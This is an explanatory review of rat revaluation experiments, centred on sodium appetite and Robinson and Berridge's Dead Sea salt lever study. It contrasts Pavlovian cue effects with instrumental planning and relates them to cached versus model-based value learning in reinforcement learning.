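# Animal revaluation experiments and how learned values extend to untried states

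## Learned value, need states and the revaluation test

In the study of animal learning, revaluation is a change in what an outcome is worth to an animal after it has learned what leads to that outcome. For example, food is worth less after a large meal, and salt is worth more when the body is short of sodium. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have used such changes, mostly in rats, to find out what animals store when they learn. A central question is whether an animal in a bodily state it has never experienced before can value an outcome correctly before trying it in that state.

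The answers seem to conflict. Rats that had only ever found very salty water disgusting approached the lever that signaled it as soon as drugs made them crave salt. Yet rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar water while hungry did not favor that lever when thirsty, unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Steven Byrnes (2024) tries to reconcile the two results in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Byrnes works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers in that field are interested in these experiments because a trained AI system will also meet situations that its training never covered.

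### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

In Pavlovian learning, a cue comes before an outcome, and the animal's behavior affects neither. Ivan Pavlov's laboratory ran a metronome shortly before giving a dog food, whether or not the dog salivated. After repeated pairings, the dog salivated to the metronome alone. In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. For example, a hungry rat presses a lever and receives a food pellet, and it then presses more.

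Pavlovian responses can persist even when they leave the animal worse off. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe this as a trade-off. Evolution has supplied responses that usually suit the kind of cue, such as approaching what signals food and moving away from what signals harm. These spare the animal from searching through all its possible actions, but make its behavior somewhat inflexible in particular cases.

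The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, since touching it had no effect, while the sugar-water lever was instrumental. That difference may explain why the rats succeeded with one and failed with the other, but the two experiments also differed in taste, need and the delay before the outcome. Byrnes doubts that the Pavlovian-instrumental distinction has to matter to the rat, even though it is important to the experimenter.

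### The three steps of the test

In a revaluation experiment, an animal first learns what leads to an outcome while it is in one need state, such as hunger. The experimenter then changes the need state, either by withholding food, water or sodium or by giving hormones or drugs that mimic a deficiency. Finally, in the extinction test, the experimenter presents the cue or lever again without the outcome and records whether the animal's behavior already fits its new need state.

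In the experiments in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, rats drank a salt solution in one compartment and water in a distinct adjacent compartment on alternate days. They could then move freely between the compartments, with no solution in either. Rats that lacked sodium preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt, and rats with normal sodium preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the experimenters swapped the two groups' deprivation states, the preferences also swapped, so a fixed preference for one compartment cannot explain the choice.

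The compartments had to be empty because a rat that lacks sodium learns from one sip of salt water that salt is now good, and anything it does afterwards could be the result of ordinary learning from that sip. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, likewise explain that withholding the outcome during the test prevents new learning about its value.

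An experiment in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) illustrates how much it can matter whether the test includes the reward. Sixteen thirsty rats earned a sugar solution by performing two actions in order, for instance pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half of them received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, straight after the session. The other half received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar. In an extinction test the next day, with no sugar available, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats with the immediate injection already performed the second action, the one closest to the sugar, less often. When the rats could later earn sugar again, both groups started at similar rates, and then the rats with the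 immediate injection quickly cut back on both actions. If the experimenters had run only the test with sugar, the totals for the half-hour session would have suggested that these rats had knowledge about the first action that they did not show before they tasted the sugar.

Extinction tests have their own weaknesses. An animal that gets nothing from a lever learns that the lever no longer brings a reward, so the first few presentations are the most informative. A new need state may also make an animal more active in general, which an experimenter could mistake for a change in value. Experimenters usually control for this with a comparison cue. Dayan and Berridge report that the rats in the salt-lever experiment did not change how they treated a second lever that signaled sugar or a third that signaled nothing.

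How the experimenter changes the need state also matters. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes mice that had pressed a lever for one flavor of Ensure, a liquid food. Before each test, they had 45 minutes of free access to either that flavor or another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, so they evidently expected that particular flavor from the lever. But they had been drinking it as they grew full, so the result doesn't show whether they could have judged its new value without tasting it. Ordinary meals raise the same problem, because an animal finishing a long meal tastes the food while nearly sated. Sodium deficiency is easier to control, because a laboratory can raise rats that have never, or hardly ever, been short of sodium.

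### Cached value and planning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward, has two standard methods for predicting value, and they give different results in a revaluation test. The simpler method keeps one number for each situation. A common rule for updating that number is the temporal-difference rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, such as "the lever has just come out", and V(s) is the stored estimate of how much reward will follow from it. The reward that arrives on this step is r, and s′ is the situation that comes next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected, and the learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. (Computer scientists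 call s a "state", but it is a different thing from a need state such as thirst.)

Suppose a squirt of very salty water has a reward of −10 and α is 0.5. The trial ends with the squirt, so V(s′) is zero. Over three trials, the value of the lever goes from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75, and it would eventually settle at −10. If a light always came on before the lever, the light would also acquire a negative value, because its estimate moves toward γ times the value of the lever. Value can therefore spread back through a chain of events without the animal representing the whole chain.

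Drugs now make the rat crave salt. The rule doesn't change V(s) at that moment, so the lever is still worth −8.75 when it next comes out, and the rat should keep away. During an extinction test r is zero, and the value rises to about −4.4 and then −2.2, approaching zero without passing it. A rat that learned only in this way might stop avoiding the lever, but it would have no reason to approach until it tasted the salt and found it good. With a reward of +10 and a lower learning rate of 0.1, it would take six tastes for the value to climb from −8.75 to just above zero. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) likewise predicts that in the salt experiment the rat would keep avoiding the lever until the salt arrives, then slowly come to approach it.

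Daw and colleagues call this way of storing value caching. A cached value is a single number with no record of which outcome produced it, so when the outcome's worth changes, the cached value can change only through new experience. Dayan and Berridge write value as V(s, m), where m is the need state. The temporal-difference rule adjusts V(s, m) for the m in which the animal is learning, and it gives "no hint" about what the value should be in another need state.

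Counting the need state as part of the situation does not help much by itself. The rat would then keep separate values for "lever out, sodium normal" and "lever out, sodium low". The second would still be at its starting value, say zero, so the rat should be indifferent to the lever. To do better, it must carry value over from other situations.

The second method is planning from a model. The animal learns what follows what, and works out values when it needs them. For a cue that one outcome follows immediately, the calculation is short:

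V(s, m) = Σ P(o | s) × r(o, m)

P(o | s) is the probability of outcome o given the cue, and r(o, m) is the worth of that outcome in need state m. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. For longer chains of events, the animal would have to search a branching tree of possible futures, which takes time and memory and can introduce errors. Caching avoids this search, and Daw and colleagues think this is why a brain would have both methods.

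Rats seem to use both. After moderate training, rats press a lever less once its food has lost value. After extensive training on one lever for one food, they keep pressing, as they would if they relied on a cached value. Daw and colleagues also review experiments with two actions and two different foods, in which even extensively trained rats remained sensitive to the loss of value. This evidence is about instrumental learning. Computational work had mostly assumed that Pavlovian learning used only cached values, and Dayan and Berridge wrote their paper to revise that assumption.

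But the salt rats needed more than a model of what follows what. The first factor in the formula, P(o | s), is an identity prediction, in this case that the lever will be followed by an intensely salty taste. If the animal fills in the second factor, r(o, m), from memory, the only value the rat in the salt experiment has for intense saltiness is disgust. A rat that planned perfectly with this value would also back away from the lever. Dayan and Berridge point out that an identity prediction is not enough unless it connects to an evaluator, something that adjusts value to the current need state. Much of the disagreement over these experiments is about where the evaluator gets its values.

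### What exactly is new to the animal

It is easy to speak of an animal in a "new situation" and run together three different kinds of novelty.

The outcome itself may be new, as when a rat encounters a food it has never tasted. The rat could not have learned from any cue to expect that taste, so it has no learned prediction of the outcome's identity to evaluate.

The need state may be new to the animal. A rat that has always had enough sodium has never experienced any outcome while short of it, including outcomes it knows well from other states.

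An animal may also know both a need state and a food or drink but never have experienced them together. For example, a laboratory rat has usually been thirsty at some time and drunk water to relieve it. If it has drunk sugar water only when hungry, sugar water while thirsty is a new combination.

The salt experiments involve a new need state and therefore a new combination, but the outcome is familiar because the rats had tasted salt many times in training. The sugar-water experiments involve only a new combination, which seems easier, yet the rats failed them. The amount of novelty therefore does not predict whether rats pass the test.

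### Three ways to pass the test

An animal might behave correctly after a change of need state because it remembers what the outcome was like in that state. Psychologists call forming such memories incentive learning, which Balleine and colleagues describe as learning about changes in value through the direct experience of consuming something. If animals rely only on these memories, they should fail every extinction test in an untried state but pass once they have consumed the outcome in that state, even if the lever was absent at the time. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found this pattern in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, which tested rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry. Making the rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing in extinction unless they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry.

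Another possibility is that the animal generalizes from a similar experience, so the value carries over to an outcome it has never met in this state. If so, success should depend on the animal's history and on how similar the old and new experiences seem to it. Byrnes retells an example from the sugar-water literature. In 1996, Shipley and Colwill found, contrary to earlier results, that thirsty rats did not need to try the sugar water first. They had used a weaker solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes to a rat much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

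Byrnes raises the same possibility for the salt experiments, though it is not his main guess. The rats' ordinary feed presumably tasted a little salty, and they may have been slightly short of sodium at some point. They could have learned from this that salt is good when they lack it. But every experience they had of the salt squirt itself was bad. Generalization would explain the result only if faint memories of mildly salty food outweighed strong, recent memories of almost the same taste that the lever predicted.

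The remaining candidate is an evaluator that needs no experience of the outcome in that state. Byrnes suggests inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that in effect contain the rule "if sodium is low, salt is good". A lack of sodium can kill, so an animal that had to learn the rule by trial and error might die first. Such an evaluator should work the first time, and only for the cue that predicts the needed substance. It should also be limited to needs that mattered in the species' evolution, so it could not cover a need that an experimenter made up. It can act only on the predictions it receives, so a rat with the right rule for thirst might still press the wrong lever if the thought of pressing does not give the evaluator a prediction of the drink.

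If animals pass an extinction test in an untried state, the result can be evidence against the memory account, which predicts that they will fail. It does not distinguish generalization from an inborn evaluator, because both allow the animals to pass. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to control what the animals ate and what they lacked from birth, or compare a need that evolution could have prepared them for with one that it could not.

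## Early experiments: rats that sought salt the first time they needed it

Salt suits revaluation experiments because an experimenter can deplete an animal's sodium within a day, and the appetite that follows is specific to sodium. From the 1960s onward, psychologists used this appetite to test whether rats in need of salt could act on what they had learned about it before they needed any. The rats did so in many different tests, but there is good reason to doubt that they were planning how to get salt.

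### From low sodium to sodium appetite

Sodium helps hold water in the blood and in the fluid around cells, so an animal that loses sodium tends to lose blood volume too. *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite* (Grove and Knight, 2024) describes the body's response. When blood pressure or blood sodium falls, the kidney releases renin, an enzyme that raises the level of the hormone angiotensin II. Angiotensin II stimulates the adrenal glands to release another hormone, aldosterone. Both hormones help the kidney retain sodium.

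Aldosterone and angiotensin II also act on the brain. Aldosterone works through a group of neurons in the hindbrain, and angiotensin II works mainly through the subfornical organ, a small forebrain structure that hormones in the blood can reach. Both pathways lead to the ventral bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a forebrain area that may combine their signals. An animal in this state will eagerly drink water as salty as the sea, which it would normally refuse.

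The appetite does not require a shortage of salt. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Rowland, 2023) describes mice in which researchers could switch on the aldosterone-sensitive neurons with a drug. Over four hours, these mice drank about 1.5 mL of a strong salt solution, while control mice drank about 0.2 mL.

Sodium appetite develops slowly. Furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium, does most of its work in one to two hours, yet the appetite takes about a day to mature. Rowland gives these figures for female rats:

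| Hours after furosemide | 0 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldosterone in the blood (pg/mL) | 220 | 510 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| Renin activity in the blood (ng/mL per hour) | 1 | 33 | 14 | 10 |
| Salt solution drunk in one hour (mL) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

Renin activity peaks early and aldosterone plateaus, while drinking keeps rising, so neither hormone alone accounts for how much the rats drink. Experimenters therefore usually wait until the next day to test the rats.

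The taste of salt does more to end the appetite than its arrival in the blood. In one experiment that Rowland reviews, rats received enough salt to make up their loss, either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. When then offered a salt solution, rats that had tasted the salt drank about 2 mL, those given it by tube up to four hours earlier drank about 3 mL, and those given no salt drank 5 mL. This fits the idea of an evaluator that responds to an experienced or predicted salty taste.

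### How experimenters induce it

The earliest method of inducing a salt appetite was to remove the adrenal glands. Without the aldosterone these glands secrete, a rat loses sodium in its urine, and the shortage raises angiotensin II, which produces the appetite. But Stouffer (2006) notes in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite* that the operation also kills cells in the hippocampus. This is a serious drawback in a study of learning because the hippocampus is involved in memory.

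Another early method was to inject formalin, which damages tissue, under the skin. Jalowiec (1968), in *The Interaction of Behavioral and Physiological Mechanisms*, attributes the resulting salt shortage to plasma leaking from blood vessels and cells being destroyed around the injection.

Furosemide is less invasive. An injection makes a rat lose about 2 milliequivalents of sodium, roughly the amount in 120 mg of table salt, and a low-sodium diet keeps it from replacing the loss. Experimenters can add deoxycorticosterone, a precursor of aldosterone that produces salt appetite even without sodium loss. A rat given both drugs has both a sodium shortage and a hormonal signal of it.

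Rats rarely experience anything like this in a laboratory. Standard rat feed contains salt, and according to Grove and Knight, rats' kidneys are so efficient that the animals can go more than a month without dietary sodium before they become significantly deficient. Rats also seem to tolerate small losses. Rowland reviews an experiment in which rats that had lost about 1 milliequivalent of sodium during a day without food drank only 0.2 milliequivalents of salt in the next hour, although plenty was available. This makes it less likely that rats learn the value of salt from minor everyday shortages, as Byrnes suggested they might, because a rat that is slightly short of sodium may have no appetite for salt to learn from.

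### Recognizing salt at the first taste

A rat could seek salt in an extinction test only if its appetite was already tied to the taste of sodium. Otherwise, it would have to drink various things and learn which one made it feel better. Rats seem to find foods that cure a vitamin deficiency this way.

In 1965, Paul Handal gave sodium-depleted rats their first chance to drink a salt solution. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) reports that the rats licked vigorously within seconds of tasting sodium chloride, even at a concentration that rats normally avoid. They did the same with sodium bicarbonate, but hardly licked potassium chloride or calcium chloride. Rats with normal sodium levels also licked little sodium chloride. A few seconds is too little time for a rat to learn that a drink relieves a deficiency. Spector concedes that the rats had probably tasted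 some salt in their feed, but they had never tasted a pure solution or used one to recover from a shortage.

*Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite* reports a conflicting result. Rats that had had a salt solution in their cages since birth did not drink more of it after an injection of aldosterone unless they had first spent some time without it. The paper interprets this as a sign that rats learn during development to connect high aldosterone with drinking salt. This is a reason to be cautious about calling the appetite "innate", but the result has other possible explanations. The injected rats did not lack sodium, and their blood sodium rose slightly. Rats with unlimited salt may have had too much sodium in their bodies for the hormone to have its usual effect, which would explain why a period without salt was enough to restore it.

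Rats will also work for salt. In 1967, David Quartermain, Neal Miller and George Wolf taught rats to press a bar for water, then depleted them of sodium and changed the reward to a mild salt solution. The rats pressed at very high rates, and the more depleted they were, the more they pressed. Depleted rats that still received water pressed very little. The difference appeared within ten minutes, before the rats could have drunk enough to replace much of the sodium they had lost. But they tasted the salt as they worked, so they could have learned during the test that pressing now produced salt.

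### Pressing for salt that never comes

Krieckhaus and Wolf removed that possibility in 1968 by testing rats with no salt available. They first trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. Three groups earned solutions of different sodium salts, one earned potassium chloride, one calcium chloride and one plain water. None of the rats needed sodium at this stage. The experimenters then depleted all six groups of sodium for the first time, let them drink as much water as they wanted and gave them an extinction test.

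The rats that had earned any of the sodium salts pressed two to three times as much as the rats that had earned potassium, calcium or water. Two other groups, one trained with sodium chloride and one with water, were not short of sodium when tested. Neither group pressed more than the sodium-depleted rats that had earned drinks without sodium.

The comparisons rule out several simple explanations. If sodium depletion had just made rats restless, the potassium and water groups would have pressed as much as the sodium groups. If salt had been a better reward than water during training, the rats trained with sodium chloride should have pressed more even without a shortage. Thirst can't explain the difference because all the rats had free access to water before the test. A cached value can't explain it either, because pressing had relieved thirst in all the groups.

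Later researchers repeated and extended the experiment. Stouffer reports that Khavari and Eisman included a sugar solution in 1971. In extinction, when pressing no longer earned anything, rats that lacked none of the drinks they had worked for did not keep pressing longer for sugar than for salt or water. Rats persisted longer only if they now lacked what pressing had earned. Coldwell and Tordoff obtained the effect with calcium in 1993, so it is not unique to sodium.

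Psychologists call this irrelevant-incentive learning because the animal does not need the outcome when it learns about it. The results show that the rats had stored something specific to sodium, but not what the sodium was connected to in their memory.

### Did the rats press because pressing had earned salt?

Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats may have planned, remembering that pressing the lever brings salt and pressing because salt was now valuable to them. They may also have pressed more without using any knowledge of what pressing does. Every rat that had earned sodium by pressing had also tasted it in that chamber, close to the lever, so the chamber and the lever were Pavlovian cues for salt. If sodium appetite makes such cues attractive or exciting, that could be enough to increase pressing.

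To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the contingency between pressing and salt, meaning how much pressing changes the chance of getting it. A common measure is:

ΔP = P(salt | press) − P(salt | no press)

In a hypothetical example, two thirsty rats are in identical chambers. One earns salt water by pressing a lever. In any few seconds, its chance of getting salt is, say, 0.1 if it presses and zero if it does not, so the difference, ΔP, is 0.1. The other rat earns plain water by pressing, and salt water arrives from time to time whether or not it presses. Its chance of getting salt is 0.1 either way, so ΔP is zero. If both rats get the same amount of salt, the chamber predicts salt equally well for both, but only the first rat has a reason to press for it.

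Both rats now become short of sodium, drink all the water they want and go back to their chambers for an extinction test. If the rats plan, the first should press much more than the second, because it expects pressing to bring salt. The second expects only water, which it no longer needs. If the increase depends on the cues, the two should press about equally, because both have learned to expect salt in the chamber.

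Dickinson and Nicholas investigated this in four experiments in *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning* (1983). They first confirmed that the effect depended on a need for sodium. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for a solution that either did or did not contain sodium. The rats trained with sodium pressed faster in extinction after the experimenters induced a sodium appetite, but not after they deprived the rats of food or water. Hunger and thirst are also strong needs, so general agitation cannot explain the result.

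The remaining experiments tested whether it mattered that pressing had earned the sodium. Some rats had earned sodium by pressing, while others had received it during training in a way that did not depend on pressing. Once they had a sodium appetite, both groups pressed about equally. Dickinson re-examined the question in 1986 and again found no difference.

That leaves the Pavlovian relationship between salt and the surroundings as the likely cause. The rats had learned that salt came in this place, and possibly that it came near this lever. When they needed sodium, those cues began to motivate them. This could increase pressing in at least two ways. The cues might invigorate whatever the rat had learned to do in their presence, in this case pressing. Or the lever itself might become attractive, so that the rat approaches and handles it, and the equipment counts some of that contact as presses.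 The difference between the groups in these experiments doesn't show which happened, but neither requires the rat to know that pressing produces salt.

Equal pressing is a null result, so it doesn't prove that rats are unable to plan for salt. Rats that received free salt while they were pressing would sometimes have had it just after a press, and they might have wrongly concluded that the press had caused it. A large effect of the cues could also have hidden a small effect of planning. But the experiments provide no evidence that the rats did plan, since the cues would have produced the same increase anyway. Removing most of the neocortex also leaves the basic lever-pressing effect intact, which suggests that it does not depend on elaborate planning.

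The rats still needed to predict salt specifically. If the chamber had only reminded them of something good to drink, rats trained with potassium would have pressed as much as rats trained with sodium, and hunger might have had the same effect as sodium appetite. But the contingency experiments suggest that the rats responded to a cue that predicted salt, without working out which action would obtain it.

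Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats seem to have valued an action correctly in an untried state, whereas rats in a very similar task did not favor a sugar-water lever when thirsty. But if the salty surroundings caused the extra pressing, the salt experiment does not show that rats can revalue an action before tasting its outcome. The two results could both be right because they depend on different things the rats had learned.

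The finding also complicates Byrnes's doubt that the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning matters to the rat. It still seems important whether the rat is responding to a prediction from its surroundings or to the expected result of its own action. Byrnes is right, though, that an experimenter's label may not describe what the animal is doing, since a lever that earns a drink can also act as a Pavlovian cue.

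### Places and flavors that had gone with salt

If cues are enough, rats should be drawn to salt cues even when they have never had to do anything to earn the salt. Krieckhaus reported in 1970 that rats short of sodium return to a place where they had earlier found it. The two-compartment experiments in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, by Stouffer and Norman White, are a more recent example. The experimenters confined the rats in each compartment during training, so the rats did not choose to go to the salt.

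Stouffer argues that these rats learned two things at the same time. They were thirsty during the eight days of training, so the compartment with water became rewarding in itself. They also learned where the salt was, but this had no visible effect until they needed sodium. The need then had to bring back the memory of salt and overcome the attraction of the water compartment.

In a comparison task, Stouffer trained rats that were already short of sodium. These rats still preferred the salt compartment when tested without a shortage. A cached value would produce this result, because the compartment would keep the attraction it gained from being paired with relief, even after the need had gone. By contrast, the rats that learned about salt before needing it preferred its compartment only while they were short of sodium.

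Rats can remember the location of salt after very little experience. Stouffer describes experiments on rats with damage to the part of the thalamus that relays taste. These rats normally don't drink more salt when they lack sodium. Rats that had drunk salt before the operation did drink more afterwards, but not if the experimenters had moved the salt. Thirty seconds of drinking before the operation was enough.

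Other researchers used flavors as cues. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) draws on two such studies from 1978, by Fudim and by Rescorla and Freberg. In this kind of experiment, rats taste a neutral flavor mixed with salt while they have enough sodium. When they later develop a sodium appetite, they seek out the flavor, even though it no longer comes with salt.

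Stouffer reviews two studies from the 1990s with similar results. Westbrook and colleagues paired an almond flavor with salt, and the rats preferred almond when they later became short of sodium. Coldwell and Tordoff gave rats one flavor with salted food and another with unsalted food. During training, the rats ate more of the unsalted food, so no liking for the salted food could have carried over to its flavor. When they became short of sodium, they still preferred the flavor that had come with the salt.

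A flavor mixed with salt is a somewhat different cue from a lever or a compartment, because the rat tastes the flavor and the salt at once and gets no advance notice of the salt. Later, the flavor may bring back the taste of salt so vividly that the rat reacts almost as if salt were in its mouth. The rat's brain would still have to assign a new value to a remembered taste, but it would not have to predict what happens next.

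In 1989, Berridge and Schulkin studied whether such flavors also become more pleasant. Researchers can measure liking from how rats react when a fluid enters their mouths. Rats stick out their tongues and lick at tastes they like, and gape at tastes they dislike. Berridge and colleagues had found in 1984 that strong salt water causes a mixture of these reactions in rats with normal sodium levels. The first time the rats became short of sodium, the gapes disappeared and only the positive reactions remained.

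Berridge and Schulkin paired salt with the bitter taste of quinine or the sour taste of citric acid while the rats had enough sodium. When the rats later lacked sodium, they came to like the taste that had been paired with salt. Dayan and Berridge cite this as evidence that a cue for salt can itself become pleasant when an animal needs salt. Reactions such as lip licking are hard to explain as part of a plan, because they don't get the rat any salt.

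In most of these experiments, rats drank the salt willingly when they learned about it, often because they were thirsty. Their later behavior therefore shows that a cue can gain value in an untried state, but not whether a strongly disliked cue can become attractive just as quickly. Robinson (2013) tested this with a lever that signaled a disgustingly salty squirt.

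## The Dead Sea salt experiment

The earlier salt experiments left open whether a new need can overcome disgust. They also left open whether rats that lacked sodium found salt cues attractive or went to them only to relieve an unpleasant state. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, addressed both questions by training rats to avoid a lever and then making them need the salt it predicted.

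### The design

The behavioral study used 12 female rats, each with a thin tube leading into its mouth. Through the tube, the experimenters could deliver 9% sodium chloride, a solution about three times as salty as seawater that rats would rarely drink by choice. The Dead Sea has a similar concentration of sodium chloride, which gives the experiment its nickname. Rats with normal sodium levels reliably gaped at the taste.

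Each rat learned about three levers. One came out of the wall with a sound, such as a tone, followed by a squirt of the salty solution. Another came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, such as white noise, followed by a squirt of 17% sugar solution. The third lever predicted nothing. The salt and sugar levers each stayed out for eight seconds, and the squirt came at the end whether or not the rat had approached or pressed the lever.

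Over at least 50 pairings of levers and squirts, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever came out, they turned away from it and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

On day 11, the experimenters ran a baseline test while the rats had normal sodium levels. On day 12, they injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone to give them their first sodium appetite, and they tested them again on day 13. The levers came out without squirts for the first half of this test, then squirts followed them in the second half, as in training. The rats then had five days of free access to salt, which restored their sodium, before another test without squirts on day 18.

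The experimenters scored the rats' behavior from slow-motion video. Each time a lever came out, they counted actions such as approaching, sniffing and nibbling, and subtracted acts of avoidance. A negative score meant that a rat mostly avoided the lever.

### The first time the lever came out

When the salt lever first appeared on day 13, before the rats had tasted the salt again, most of them went to it immediately, even if they had been far away. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. A change this large in their overall score would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such experiments (p = 0.001).

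The rats also pressed the salt lever down over ten times as much as on any previous day. They had hardly touched it before, so this ratio exaggerates the change. The sugar lever, which the rats had always liked, is a better comparison, and Dayan and Berridge describe the salt lever as having become nearly as attractive.

After the salt lever's first appearance, all the rats stayed within 8 centimeters of it. One rat had gone to the spot before the lever came out. Robinson and Berridge point out that the wall and the slot were partial cues too, which fits the earlier finding that rats short of sodium return to places where they have tasted salt.

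A rat that relied on a cached value would have needed several good-tasting squirts before it approached the lever, but these rats approached it before receiving any. In the second half of the test, the salty squirts returned and the rats now liked them, but the lever did not become more attractive. If the rats had been learning the lever's new value from the squirts, their scores should have risen over these trials.

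### What the other levers rule out

The drugs might have made the rats restless, or more likely to chew whatever was in front of them. Furosemide also makes rats lose water, so they might have become interested in anything that signaled a drink.

The sugar lever is a check on these explanations. It also predicted a squirt of fluid, but the rats approached it no more on day 13 than before. This is not decisive on its own, because they already approached the sugar lever so often that they may have had little room to increase. The lever that predicted nothing is a better check. The rats had almost never approached it, so any general increase in activity or chewing should have been easy to see, but they continued to ignore it.

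A fourth lever that predicted an unpleasant taste without sodium, such as bitter quinine, would have made the test stronger. The drugs might have made the rats less averse to bad tastes in general, and their responses to the sugar and control levers couldn't show this. But a rat that had only stopped disliking the salt would have had no obvious reason to grasp and nibble the salt lever. Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment also makes this explanation less likely, since their sodium-depleted rats pressed more for sodium but not for potassium or calcium.

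Rats differ in how they respond to a cue for food. Some, called sign-trackers, approach the cue itself, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the place where the food will arrive. The experimenters had screened three-quarters of the rats for this difference in advance, using a separate lever that signaled a sugar pellet in a dish. Both types later approached the salt lever equally, which suggests that the result was not peculiar to sign-trackers, although the groups were too small to reveal a modest difference.

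### Reactions to the lever and to the salt

The rats' facial and tongue movements also changed. When their sodium levels were normal, they had shown disgust as the salt lever came out, but on day 13 over 80% of them made liking reactions instead. These reactions came near the end of the lever's presentation, when the squirt was due, although no squirts were given during this part of the test.

The second half of the test, when the squirts of salt solution returned, showed whether the rats were right to expect something good from the lever. Liking reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and six times as frequent as they had been to the lever alone. Disgust reactions fell to less than half their previous level but did not vanish, so such strong salt water may have remained somewhat unpleasant even to a rat that needed sodium.

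That night, the experimenters gave the rats a bottle of 3% salt solution in their home cages, along with food and water. The rats drank an average of 20.67 ml, compared with 2.67 ml when their sodium levels were normal. This confirms that the drugs had produced a strong appetite for salt. The rats drank the solution only after the lever test, so drinking it could not have taught them to approach the lever.

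### When the need went away

The rats' salt intake returned to normal over the next two to five days. When the salt lever came out again on day 18, they were much less attracted to it than on day 13, and some of their old avoidance had returned. They had not tasted the 9% solution since the day 13 test.

This result counts against the idea that the rats had forgotten their disgust, or that the drugs had permanently altered how they saw the lever. It is also hard to explain with a cached value, because the most recent squirts after the lever had tasted good. A cached value should therefore have been higher on day 18 than before the drugs, whatever the rats' sodium level.

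The day 18 test is harder to interpret than the day 13 test. By then, the rats had tasted the salty solution as both disgusting and pleasant, and they had drunk the weaker solution at home while their appetite faded, so they could have learned something about the value of salt in each state. The pleasant squirts on day 13 may also have left the lever with some lasting attraction, which would explain why avoidance returned only in part. The strongest evidence for revaluation without retasting therefore comes from the first half of the day 13 test.

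### How far the result can be trusted

Twelve rats is a small sample, but the effect was large and Robinson and Berridge report it in essentially all of them. If the new need state had made no difference, and each rat had been as likely to move away from the lever as toward it, the chance of at least 11 of the 12 moving toward it would have been 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the change. A sample this size is much less useful for estimating how strong the attraction usually is, or what share of rats would fail to show it.

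The experimenters compared each rat with itself on earlier days, which avoids differences between groups. But all the rats went through the same sequence of normal, low and restored sodium, so something else that changed between day 11 and day 13, such as the stress of the injections, could in principle have affected the result. It would have had to change the rats' responses to the salt lever but not to the other two.

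Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever might have helped, because it taught the rats that a metal lever could be attractive. Rats without this experience might not have nibbled the salt lever so readily. But the sugar training cannot fully explain the nibbling, since the rats did not treat the lever that predicted nothing in the same way. They must have remembered which lever went with salt. An experimenter could test how much the sugar training contributed by training another group with the salt lever alone.

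The lever did not taste of salt, and pressing it had never produced any, so a rat that was simply working out how to relieve its need for salt would have had no reason to nibble it. The nibbling therefore supports the claim that the lever itself had become attractive.

The rats' attraction to the cue led them to a piece of metal that was no use to them, but the same tendency makes more sense outside the laboratory, where cues for salt are usually close to the salt itself. An animal drawn toward such cues will often reach the salt without a plan. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of elephants in Kenya that had chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain.

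The experiment cannot show whether rats in a new need state would choose the right action, because the rats never had to choose between an action that brought salt and one that brought sugar. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with reports that rats fail to pursue actions that would bring salt until they have tasted it in the new state. They suggest that their own rats succeeded because they had a distinctive Pavlovian cue to attract them. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly, because it had no instrumental version with the same rats, solution and timing.

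Timing may also matter. The salty squirt had always arrived within eight seconds of the lever's appearance, so the rats had to anticipate only one event, and it was seconds away. Their liking reactions came toward the end of that interval, as if the lever had reminded them of the taste just when it was due. The experiment did not test whether rats could revalue an outcome that was minutes away or several steps removed.

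The experimenters controlled every squirt, so we can be confident that the rats had only ever found intense salt disgusting. It is less certain that needing salt was completely new to them, because Byrnes suggested that they may have had mild shortages before.

### Experiments in other laboratories

As of December 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment, using a lever that predicts a disgustingly salty squirt. Several experiments have tested parts of the result.

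The closest extension comes from Dartmouth College and uses places instead of levers. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (Chang and Smith, 2018) describes the procedure and gives results from an experiment that Chang, Smith and three colleagues had published the year before. The work comes from a separate laboratory, though Kyle Smith had previously published with Berridge.

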